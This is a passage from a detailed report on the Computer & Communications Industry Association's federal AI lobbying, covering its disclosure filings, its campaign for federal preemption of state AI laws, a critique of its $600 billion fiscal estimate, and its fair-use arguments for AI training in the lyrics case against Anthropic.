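# The Computer &amp; Communications Industry Association's federal lobbying on AI: state-law preemption, copyright and foreign AI rules

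## What CCIA is and what its lobbying disclosures show

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade association in Washington that represents technology companies before Congress, federal agencies, the courts, state legislatures and foreign governments. It has pursued three aims with the federal government on artificial intelligence (AI). It wants Congress to set one national rule that overrides state AI laws (preemption). It argues that training AI models on copyrighted works is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. It also urges American trade officials to treat certain foreign AI rules as trade barriers, including the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which regulates AI systems by the risk they pose.

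Smaller computer companies founded CCIA in 1972, when IBM dominated the business, and the association became known for backing antitrust cases against bigger firms, first IBM and later Microsoft. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta have now been members for years, and CCIA has come to oppose antitrust bills aimed at them. When the House took up four such bills in 2021, CCIA had outside lobbyists working on them. ProPublica's lobbying database lists Kendrick Meek, a former Florida congressman, as one of those lobbyists.

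All four of those companies build AI models, and authors have sued Apple, Google and Meta over books used as training data. Some of CCIA's best-known members therefore need courts to accept its reading of fair use as a defence.

Matthew Schruers is CCIA's chief executive. Brian McMillan heads its US policy work, and Burke Kappler, who spent 19 years at the Federal Trade Commission, directs its litigation centre. CCIA (2026) announced both appointments in May 2026 and described the litigation portfolio as "expanding". The law requires CCIA to cover McMillan's meetings on Capitol Hill in a public quarterly report, but not Kappler's briefs.

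### What the law makes CCIA disclose

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995, an organisation that employs its own lobbyists must register with the Senate and the House once its lobbying costs pass a threshold, which has been $16,000 a quarter since January 2025. Outside firms register separately for each client that pays them more than $3,500 a quarter. The Act defines a lobbyist as a paid person who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who sees a few senators a year can fall outside this definition, so the absence of Schruers's name from CCIA's reports does not mean that he has no contact with lawmakers.

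The Act defines a lobbying contact as a communication with a covered official in Congress or the executive branch about federal legislation, regulations, programmes or nominations. Its exceptions cover much of what CCIA does, including testimony to congressional committees, statements for the hearing record, written comments in public proceedings, and replies to a Federal Register notice that go to the official named in it. Court briefs are not lobbying contacts because judges are not covered officials. Background research counts as lobbying only if the staff who do it intend it at the time for use in a lobbying contact.

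Because of these exceptions, the lobbying reports show a fair amount of CCIA's preemption campaign but rather little of its work on copyright and trade. Preemption requires an act of Congress, and meetings with members and their staff count as lobbying. CCIA argues copyright largely in comments to the Copyright Office and in court briefs. On trade, it relies heavily on written submissions to the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), such as CCIA (2025), which responded to a Federal Register notice about foreign trade barriers.

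Registrants file those reports on Form LD-2 within 20 days of the end of each quarter. They submit them to the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who interpret the Act for filers in their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2014) and review that guidance twice a year. Each report gives one spending total for the quarter. A separate page for each broad issue area lists the specific issues, the lobbyists who worked on them, and the chambers and agencies contacted. Filers do not name the legislators or officials they contacted.

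The spending total is a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000. A trade association can calculate it using Method A or Method C (Method B is for certain charities). Method A uses the LDA's definitions, which cover only federal lobbying. Method C uses section 162(e) of the tax code, which stops businesses from deducting lobbying costs. Method C also counts state lobbying and appeals to the general public, but covers fewer officials in the federal executive branch. Two associations that do identical work can therefore report different totals. ProPublica says some organisations also include money that does not belong in the report, such as the cost of lobbying state governments or of other legal work.

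CCIA also lobbies state governments. The State of Wisconsin's entry for the *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)* lists a 2026 bill on app stores among its interests there. Whether CCIA's federal total includes the cost of such work depends on which expense-reporting method it selects on its federal disclosure form.

### CCIA's reports for late 2025 and mid-2026

CCIA describes its AI lobbying in two of its lobbying reports, one from 2025 and one from 2026. Both list its registration number, 10332, and its Massachusetts Avenue address, and Daniel Johnson signed both for the association. The later one, CCIA's *Lobbying Report* (2026), covers the second quarter of 2026 and is dated 18 July, two days before the deadline. CCIA enters its spending on the form, but the text versions of these two reports omit the amount.

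Seven issue pages follow, on the computer industry, immigration, trade, copyright and patents, tax, telecommunications, and intelligence. Most of the AI entries are on the computer-industry page, where CCIA lists "AI Preemption", "AI Package", "AI Voluntary Commitments" and, twice, "Artificial Intelligence". None of these entries has a bill number, so it is hard to tell which proposal "AI Package" refers to. The same page includes the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give people rights over AI-generated replicas of their voice and likeness. For all of this, CCIA names eight bodies: the two chambers of Congress, the Federal Communications Commission, the Copyright Office, USTR, the patent office, the Federal Trade Commission and the International Trade Administration. The form has no way to match a body to an issue, so CCIA may have raised preemption with all eight or only with Congress.

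The relevant entry on the copyright page is "generative AI", in a list that runs from music licensing to patent reform. The agencies listed are the Copyright Office and the patent office. The page also lists "RAIA", which could mislead a reader searching for AI because it stands for the Restoring the America Invents Act, a patent bill.

On the trade page, CCIA lists "International Digital Policy", platform regulation in South Korea and Australia, and the Chip Security Act, a bill to make sellers of advanced chips track where their exports end up. That page has no entry for foreign AI law. The computer-industry page adds "Digital Trade Barriers" and "DMA", the EU's Digital Markets Act. The EU AI Act appears nowhere in the report. CCIA could have discussed it with USTR under "International Digital Policy" or "Digital Trade Barriers", but the filing doesn't show that it did.

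The form lists the White House only on the intelligence page, alongside encryption and export controls, so CCIA did not report lobbying the White House on preemption in that quarter.

The earlier *Lobbying Report*, which CCIA signed on 20 January 2026 for the last quarter of 2025, differs in one respect that matters here.

| Subject | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
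| AI in general | "Artificial Intelligence" | "Artificial Intelligence", "AI Package", "AI Voluntary Commitments" |
| State AI laws | No specific entry | "AI Preemption" |
| Copyright and likeness | "generative AI", "Digital Replicas", NO FAKES Act | The same |
| Trade | "Digital Trade Barriers", "International Digital Policy", DMA, Korean and Australian platform rules, Chip Security Act | The same |
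| EU AI Act | No entry | No entry |
| Lobbyists | Brian McMillan, Michael Marn | The same |

CCIA first gave preemption its own line in its lobbying disclosures in 2026, but it may have lobbied on the subject earlier under "Artificial Intelligence", a label broad enough to cover any amount of such work. Preemption was already an active issue in the fourth quarter of 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* notes that President Trump signed an executive order on a national AI framework on 11 December.

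The "AI Preemption" entry is better evidence of recent lobbying than it may look, because someone had to add it, while much of the rest of the text is old. Both reports still list H.R. 8152, a privacy bill that expired with the 2021–22 Congress. In the report for late 2025, "HR 633" precedes the title of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against non-consensual intimate images, and "Patent Reform" comes a few items later. The mid-2026 report reads "HR 633 Patent Reform", apparently because someone deleted the act's title but left its number in front of the next remaining item. When CCIA carries entries forward like this, an old entry is weak evidence that anyone held a meeting on it that quarter. The same caution applies to "Generative AI" and the trade entries, which are identical in both reports.

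The two lobbyists appear on every page of both reports. McMillan came to CCIA from Congress, where he was chief counsel to a member of the House Judiciary Committee, according to CCIA's profile *Brian McMillan*. Before that, he advised the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' group, on technology. Marn was a legislative assistant to Senator Marsha Blackburn, according to CCIA's profile *Michael Marn*. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored the NO FAKES Act and in July 2025 led the Senate vote against a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Marn therefore knows firsthand one of the offices that the preemption campaign had to win over, though we can't tell from this what he argued for CCIA.

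### Money, outside firms and the political action committee

CCIA's federal lobbying staff is small, with two in-house lobbyists. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 111 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Google's parent, and 86 for Meta in the second quarter of 2026. Those counts include people at outside firms, so they are not directly comparable with CCIA's in-house figure, but the gap is still wide.

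The companies spent far more than the trade associations Issue One tracked. Between April and June, Meta spent nearly $6 million, Alphabet $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Among the trade associations, TechNet, which represents technology executives, spent $440,000 and NetChoice spent $60,000. Issue One gives no figure for CCIA.

That quarter was not unusual for the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta spent $7.1 million and Alphabet $4.13 million on lobbying in the first three months of the year. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.29 million, Amazon $17.89 million and Alphabet $13.10 million over the whole of 2025. These three CCIA members together spent more than $57 million on their own lobbying that year. Money does not directly buy them a position that belongs to an industry rather than to one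 company with a case in court, but CCIA can offer one.

The AI share of CCIA's total can't be calculated, because the form gives a single sum for seven issue pages and the same two people worked on all of them. Counts of "AI lobbyists" have a similar limitation, since they don't show how much of each person's work concerned AI. The consumer group Public Citizen searched the disclosures for AI terms and found in *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, had reported work on AI at least once in 2025. A lobbyist who spent an afternoon on AI counts the same as one who worked on nothing else all year.

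At least five outside firms have registered to lobby for CCIA. According to U.S. Senate records, the Ben Barnes Group registered in July 2013, Blank Rome Government Relations in November 2017 and the law firm Hogan Lovells in April 2022. ArentFox Schiff registered in September 2021 and Kelsay Strategies in October 2023. These dates do not show which firms still work for CCIA, because a client entry can outlast the engagement. CCIA's own quarterly total should include what it pays these firms for lobbying, so adding the firms' reported income would count the same money twice.

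CCIA also has a tiny political action committee, which can give to candidates' campaigns. In the first half of 2023 it took in $4,899.96, spent $5,596.07 and ended with $20,869.75 in the bank, according to ProPublica's *Computer And Communications Industry Association Pac MID-YEAR Filings*. An established committee may give a candidate $5,000 per election, so half a year's spending would have covered one full contribution. The committee still exists, and Schruers signed its report for the second half of 2025 (Computer & Communications Industry Association PAC, 2026). Even if the committee has grown since 2023, campaign money is probably not an important part of CCIA's influence.

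### Where the positions come from

Filers name the issues they lobbied on, but the LD-2 form has no field for their position. An association of state legislators lobbying to keep its members' laws could enter "AI Preemption," the same words CCIA used. Likewise, either a record label or a software company could write "generative AI" on the copyright page.

Evidence of CCIA's positions has to come from what it publishes and signs. In October 2025, CCIA told USTR that "potential challenges to the development of AI" were among the barriers facing American digital exporters. In January 2026, CCIA (2026) complained to USTR about foreign copyright and technology rules that "threaten the economic viability of U.S. AI exports". These documents are public comments, not LDA filings, and are far more specific than anything on the trade page of the lobbying reports.

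CCIA's plainest early statement on preemption in 2026 is a letter to Congress dated 28 January, which McMillan signed for the association. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) lists the other signatories, who include Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform and several free-market groups. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) reproduces the text, which backs a federal approach that "temporarily preempts certain state laws and regulations specific to artificial intelligence". This request is narrower than the two words on CCIA's form would suggest, because the signatories wanted the states held off for a limited period while Congress worked out a lasting national framework.

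## The campaign for a single federal AI rule in place of state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget bill. It would have barred states and local governments from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The version the House passed exempted criminal laws, laws that make AI easier to deploy, and laws that treat AI like any comparable technology. A state could still have prosecuted a fraud committed with a chatbot, but it could not have enforced a civil law written specifically for chatbots.

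CCIA (2025) welcomed the proposal on 13 May. Schruers said the association was "encouraged by the proposed moratorium on inconsistent AI regulatory processes". The word "inconsistent" was his own addition, since the moratorium would have stopped state laws even if they were all identical.

### How the moratorium failed

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, introduced a nearly identical Senate version without the exemption for criminal laws, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank. The bill was moving through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority but excludes provisions with only an incidental effect on the budget. After the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied the moratorium more closely to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD),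 which pays states to extend internet access. The bill added $500 million to BEAD. The Center for American Progress argued that the revised condition probably applied to the programme's full $42.5 billion, so a state that kept its AI laws might have risked money it was already counting on.

Cruz then negotiated with Blackburn, whose home state of Tennessee protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Their compromise shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition could have undone the exemptions, and Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Cruz was among the 99, so the margin overstates how many senators opposed preemption in principle.

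The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, later wrote that the provision would have eliminated almost all targeted state AI regulation and "replaced it with nothing". Many politicians who wanted a national rule came to share this objection.

CCIA argues that existing law already covers most of the issues AI raises. In October 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked which regulations were holding AI back. CCIA responded in *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025) that issues such as discrimination and consumer safety arise in many industries, and that the laws already covering them can cover AI too. It said new rules should address only what is unique to the technology.

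CCIA also acknowledged to the White House that it had "not identified specific regulations that are already in effect" that harm AI development, after state legislatures had, by its own count, passed nearly 200 AI laws in a session. Its case therefore rested on future laws and on the cumulative cost of complying with what the industry calls a patchwork of different laws. Its main example was a California privacy regulation that lets people opt out of automated processing in significant decisions. An earlier draft would have required risk assessments for all AI training, but the California agency dropped that requirement before adopting the rule.

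In its comments, CCIA asked the administration to work with Congress on a law "at least partially preempting" state AI regulation. Where Congress did preempt state rules, CCIA wanted it to do so fully. It argued that a federal minimum, which states could exceed, would produce the "regulatory morass" that preemption is meant to avoid.

### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, with $39 billion coming from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from extra tax. Wagener published it on 28 November, while Congress was considering attaching preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

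Wagener bases his estimate of the contract saving on the $126 billion the federal government spent on professional services in the 2024 fiscal year, or about $1.3 trillion over a decade. He assumes that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive and that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%. He multiplies these to get a 3% saving, and assumes that competition for contracts would lead contractors to pass all of it on to the government.

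That multiplication is correct only if 20% means twenty more workers in every hundred. According to CCIA (2026), about two in five US adults use generative AI at work, and those workers report the 15% gain. If 20% means an increase on that two in five, it adds eight workers in every hundred, which would reduce the saving to about $16 billion.

Wagener bases the tax revenue estimate on a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's fiscal forecaster, expects an economy of about $44 trillion that year, so 1.5% is roughly $660 billion. Wagener's table reaches that level in a straight line, with $47 billion of added GDP in 2026 and $272 billion in 2030. The arithmetic is correct. The ten annual additions sum to $3,244 billion, and federal revenue has historically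 averaged 17.3% of GDP, which gives $561 billion in revenue.

The 1.5% in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025) is the difference between an economy that has generative AI and one that doesn't. Wagener attributes the whole difference to preemption, but that makes sense only if AI would add nothing to GDP by 2035 in a country that kept its state laws. He himself writes more cautiously that without preemption, adoption would "likely slow significantly" and most of the benefits would arrive after the ten-year window. Arnon based the forecast on early adoption data and the spread of older technologies, and did not assume that Congress would override the states. The 1.5% may therefore be closer to what would happen without preemption than to what preemption would add.

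Halving the adoption effect halves the result.

| Adoption effect of preemption | Added tax | Contract savings | Total, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As CCIA assumes | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
| Half | $280.5 billion | $19.5 billion | $300 billion |
| A quarter | $140.3 billion | $9.8 billion | $150 billion |
| A tenth | $56.1 billion | $3.9 billion | $60 billion |

CCIA offers no evidence for choosing one row over another. It describes three ways differing state laws could slow adoption: vendors spend time on state-specific features, each state becomes a smaller market, and the risk of lawsuits raises insurance costs. All three are plausible, but Wagener doesn't measure any of them.

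Two other figures suggest that the top row is too high. Penn Wharton, in what Arnon calls a very preliminary analysis, puts AI's total effect on federal deficits at $400 billion over the same ten years, $200 billion less than CCIA credits to preemption alone. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* notes that the CBO's February 2026 outlook already includes a 0.1 percentage point increase in annual productivity growth from AI. The CBO made that forecast with no preemption law in place, so its baseline contains a good part of the growth that Wagener attributes to preemption.

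Wagener's best defence is that he chose the lowest of four forecasts. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add about $4.5 trillion a year to GDP, nearly seven times the Penn Wharton figure. If Goldman is right, preemption would need to account for only about 15% of AI's contribution to produce the same $561 billion. The speed of AI progress since 2025 makes the larger forecasts easier to believe, but it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on state law.

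The estimate has also changed considerably. In May 2025, while the moratorium was in the budget bill, Wagener put the benefit at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). He assumed that AI would add 0.4 percentage points to growth every year, which compounds to about 4% of GDP over a decade, compared with the 1.5% he used in November. The tax gain was only $204 billion because he counted a flat $120 billion of extra output each year instead of letting the gains accumulate. His November method lets them accumulate, and the tax estimate nearly tripled even though the assumed effect of AI on the economy fell by more than half.

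Both papers called for official estimates of a bill's fiscal impact to include the benefits. Counting them would have helped the moratorium's supporters in May, when they had to show that it belonged in a budget bill.

### Counting the state laws

CCIA has published different totals for the AI laws that states enacted in 2025. Its October comments say "nearly 200" out of more than 1,100 proposals, and a footnote adds that the list may be incomplete. The accompanying press release, CCIA (2025), rounds this to 200. A month later, Wagener counted 131 enacted out of 1,134 introduced. The Transparency Coalition, a group that favours AI regulation, found just over 70 new laws in more than two dozen states, according to CFO Dive.

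Timing explains some of the gap. Wagener used National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) data last updated on 10 July, before California's governor had acted on that year's main bills. His table lists 3 enacted laws for California, 12 for Texas, and 10 each for Utah and North Dakota. It therefore omits SB 53, the California law on safety at the largest AI developers.

The number of state AI laws also depends on what counts as one. CCIA's *State Artificial Intelligence Landscape 2025* (2025) sorts state measures into six types: safety rules for advanced models, chatbot restrictions, watermarking, deepfakes, digital replicas, and study groups. The association objects in varying degrees to the first five and calls the study groups "beneficial". A total that includes study groups overstates the burden on companies. The total does not affect the $600 billion figure, however, because Wagener's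 calculation does not use the number of laws.

### From executive order to federal framework

The attempt to use the defence bill met the same opposition as the moratorium. Members of Congress objected in a letter of 26 November released by Rep. Matsui's office (2025). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech" that would stop states protecting children from predatory applications. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, gave a similar warning about laws "safeguarding kids online" (S&P Global, 2025). The NCSL's leaders, a Democrat from Illinois and a Republican from Montana, said overriding the states would undermine the democratic process and disregard bipartisan work.

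In its state report, CCIA accepts that younger users need more protection, but it prefers media literacy and parental tools. It also wants the people who make deepfakes, not developers, to be liable for them. This is narrower protection than the chatbot laws provide. CCIA joined a coalition against California's SB 243, which requires chatbot companies to report on conversations about self-harm, but the governor signed it.

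Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money not needed to build networks. It revived Cruz's use of broadband money as leverage, but it could not create the national rule CCIA wanted. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, said of the plan that "only Congress can actually enact one". The following month CCIA signed the coalition letter asking Congress for temporary preemption.

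The order also led to the White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the framework asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Crowell & Moring's *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws* (2026) explains that it also called for age checks and stronger parental controls. The framework left the copyright dispute over AI training to the courts.

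Schruers responded less warmly to the framework than he had to the moratorium, and did not mention preemption or the states. He said the framework "underscores the urgency" of American leadership in AI, urged Congress to work closely with industry, and warned that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge". The warning may have been aimed at the age checks, since CCIA has sued to block state laws that require app stores to verify users' ages, and won a preliminary injunction in Texas.

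Privacy advocates thought the framework gave the industry too much. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called it "light on protection" in EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) was more favourable, and described the consensus that had emerged since the Senate vote that there should be no preemption without a national framework.

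Meanwhile, CCIA kept fighting bills in state capitals. It opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing on 4 March. On 7 May its state policy manager, Kyle Sepe, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning that the bill risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lamont, a Democrat, signed the bill anyway. The argument against fragmentation is hard to win with a governor, because one state cannot make the country's laws uniform and can only decline to legislate while it waits for Congress.

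### The FRONTIER Act and the turn to a floor

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. CCIA reported lobbying on "AI Preemption" during the same quarter.

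Industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose the bipartisan AI bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 16 June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent wrote to Congress asking it to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They argued that a freeze would limit their ability to act while AI was advancing quickly.

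The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those that also spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. The bill would also require developers to report serious safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

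Its preemption clause would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office identifies California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. States would keep their generally applicable laws, protections for minors, rules on how people and businesses use AI, and rules for their own procurement.

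This would have been a limited victory for CCIA. The clause clearly covers only one of the six types of state measure in its 2025 report, the safety rules for advanced models. Many of the chatbot, deepfake and digital-replica laws, which produce much of the patchwork CCIA complains about, would probably survive. In return, CCIA's largest members could face federal audits and fines. On 28 July, Trahan's office published praise for the bill from nine organisations, which did not include CCIA.

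The bill made little progress. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released a new summary that changed the clause to floor preemption, under which the federal rules would be a minimum and state laws with stronger protections would stand. Trahan has not yet released the full text.

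CCIA rejected this arrangement in October 2025. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, Schruers described the association's aim more broadly. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes him as saying that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". As an example, he cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. He added that differing rules burden small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from difficult states.

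The argument about small businesses is stronger for some state laws than for others. SB 53 applies mainly to large developers, and CCIA criticised it for this in its 2025 report, arguing that small companies can also build dangerous models. A start-up that sells a chatbot in twenty states is more plausibly harmed by the patchwork of state laws, but the FRONTIER Act would do little to help it.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, answered that states had acted because Congress had not, and that their experiments give federal lawmakers models to copy. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and let states handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud. He objected to a three-year freeze, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Butler argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections. He said a federal law that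 strong could become the common standard in practice, and courts could settle direct conflicts under the existing rule that federal law prevails.

Butler's proposal raises the question of whether harmonised rules, as Schruers uses the term, require a ban on state laws. If most states saw no need to go beyond a demanding federal floor, companies would have something close to a single rule without such a ban. CCIA has not said publicly whether it would accept that, and Keith reports no answer from Schruers on the panel. CCIA released its 2026 survey of state AI laws the same day, and its state policy director, Megan Stokes, again called for "a consistent national approach", according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). She did not mention a floor either, so the October 2025 comments remain CCIA's clearest statement of its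 position on the question.

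## The defence of AI training as fair use

A company that trains a language model first copies the text the model will learn from. Copyright law gives authors control over copying, so a developer without a licence needs a defence, and CCIA argues that fair use provides one. Courts decide fair use case by case, weighing four factors in the Copyright Act.

### The four factors applied to song lyrics

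Concord Music Group and other music publishers are suing the AI company Anthropic for training its Claude models on song lyrics. In April 2026, CCIA and two other industry groups, NetChoice and A.I. Progress, filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic (CCIA, 2026). The brief concentrates on the first and fourth fair-use factors, and CCIA's older comments to federal agencies cover the other two.

Under the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, courts ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a further purpose or different character. CCIA argues that lyrics exist to be performed and enjoyed, while a developer copies them to analyse statistical relationships among fragments of text. It also says that a company wanting to supply lyrics on demand could build an ordinary database with far less computing power.

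The publishers rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol made from another artist's photograph. The Court held that licensing the portrait to illustrate a magazine was not transformative, because the photograph served the same purpose. The publishers say this tightened the test. CCIA says the Court only confirmed that purpose is what matters, and that training a model and singing a song have different purposes. CCIA's argument is strong if "the use" means only the training, but weaker if it includes the model's output, because some of that output is song lyrics and the purposes start to overlap.

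The second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, usually favours the owners of creative works such as lyrics. *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association and Internet Association*, filed with the patent office in January 2020, says this factor has little relevance when the copies give the public no substitute for the original.

The third factor is how much of the work the user copied, and developers generally copy whole works. The 2020 comments defend this by citing *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, allowed Google to scan entire books for a search engine. Google needed every page because readers could not reliably find out from a partial scan whether a word appeared in the book. That reasoning applies less well to training, because a model would be much the same without any one song. CCIA told the Copyright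 Office in 2023 that each work's contribution is "de minimis". A developer can still argue that it needs complete texts, and a very large number of them.

The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the work, and CCIA says only substitution counts. On that view, a model that reproduces a protected lyric may take a sale from the publisher, but a model that helps someone write a new song creates lawful competition. The publishers answer with a theory called market dilution, under which a flood of new AI-generated lyrics harms the market for existing ones even if none of them copies a protected line.

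CCIA's best reply to the dilution theory uses the example of a children's book set at a zoo. If a model helps people write other zoo stories, the book's author loses readers whether or not the developer trained on that book. CCIA concludes that the fourth factor can't cover this harm, because it falls equally on authors whose work nobody copied. The example shows that dilution is hard to trace to the copying of any one book. But the model couldn't write zoo stories if its developer had copied no books, so authors as a group may have a complaint that none of them can prove alone.

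### From search engines to models that write

In October 2019, the patent office asked whether copyright law needed to change for AI. CCIA and the Internet Association, a trade group for large internet companies, said it did not. They relied on cases about book search, image search and plagiarism detection, none of which involved a system that produced writing a reader might choose over a book. They concluded that copying for an AI database "never substitutes for the original works" and wrote that authors "have no expectation of remuneration".

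In its October 2023 response to a Copyright Office inquiry, CCIA treated training and output separately. It argued that training is fair use whatever the model later produces, because the model, like a video recorder, has many lawful uses. CCIA said that a user who requests and publishes an infringing text should generally be liable for it.

CCIA also opposed almost every duty the Office had asked about, including a consent requirement, compulsory and collective licensing, and any obligation to notify authors or to disclose training data outside litigation. It said that copyright owners who objected could use paywalls or a robots.txt file to request that web crawlers stay away from their sites. Developers' compliance with such a request would be largely voluntary, because CCIA said that ignoring one should not affect the fair use analysis, though it also said its members would not do so intentionally.

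In December 2023, CCIA replied to critics including the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and had pointed to a growing market in licences for AI training. CCIA called this argument circular because copyright owners lose fees only if developers need a licence. It added that many of the deals gave developers access to paywalled material they could not otherwise collect.

It also told the Office that a language model "does not contain anyone's expression". Its position five weeks earlier was weaker. It had acknowledged that a model may appear to have "memorized" a work that recurs in its training data, and that the model's output can then infringe. Developers remove duplicates to prevent this, but that is difficult with popular lyrics because they appear on so many websites.

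CCIA's account of who creates AI-assisted work has also shifted. In 2023 it said that prompting a model should never be enough, by itself, to earn a copyright in the output. In the lyrics case it compared models to cameras and word processors and said the human user "remains the locus of creative decision-making". Both statements can be true of a songwriter who reworks a draft line by line, but they are harder to reconcile when someone types one request and posts the output.

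### The Copyright Office's report and the California rulings

CCIA had asked both agencies to adopt a bright-line rule in favour of training, partly to prevent "erroneous decisions" by courts. The Copyright Office declined. In its report on generative AI training, released in pre-publication form in May 2025, it accepted that training can be fair use but said that some uses would not qualify. On the fourth fair-use factor, which concerns market harm, it endorsed the theory of market dilution, reasoning that the speed and volume of AI output could depress the market for the kinds of work the systems were trained on.

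CCIA (2025) welcomed the first point and attacked the second. Schruers said the report "repeatedly puts a thumb on the scale against the public interest". He argued that the report's theory would let rights holders block any use with a general effect on the market, even one that did not affect them. His argument overstates the theory's reach, because a court that finds market harm must still weigh it against the other three factors. Schruers also stressed that courts, not the Office, make the critical decisions. In the lyrics case, CCIA told the judge she owed the report no deference.

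Two federal judges in California ruled on the question the following month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on books was "quintessentially transformative". He rejected the dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative but took the dilution argument seriously. Meta won because the evidence before him did not prove such harm.

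CCIA cites these as two courts that reached the same conclusion. They did reach the same result, but Chhabria also explained in his opinion what future plaintiffs would need to prove. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) notes that one of the two judges said such copying will often be illegal. CCIA calls Chhabria's discussion of dilution an "advisory opinion" because it did not decide the case and the parties had barely briefed it.

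The rulings also left developers open to liability for how they obtain their copies. Anthropic settled separate claims about pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement won final approval in July 2026. CCIA referred to "lawfully acquired" works in its December 2023 reply, but its lyrics brief does not discuss how developers acquire works.

### What CCIA asks of Congress and the administration

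Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing in July 2025 on AI companies' use of pirated books. The novelist David Baldacci testified that when ChatGPT was asked for a plot in his style, it produced one within seconds that drew on elements of his novels. Days later Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue companies that train on their work without consent. Another bill, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners subpoena developers' training records.

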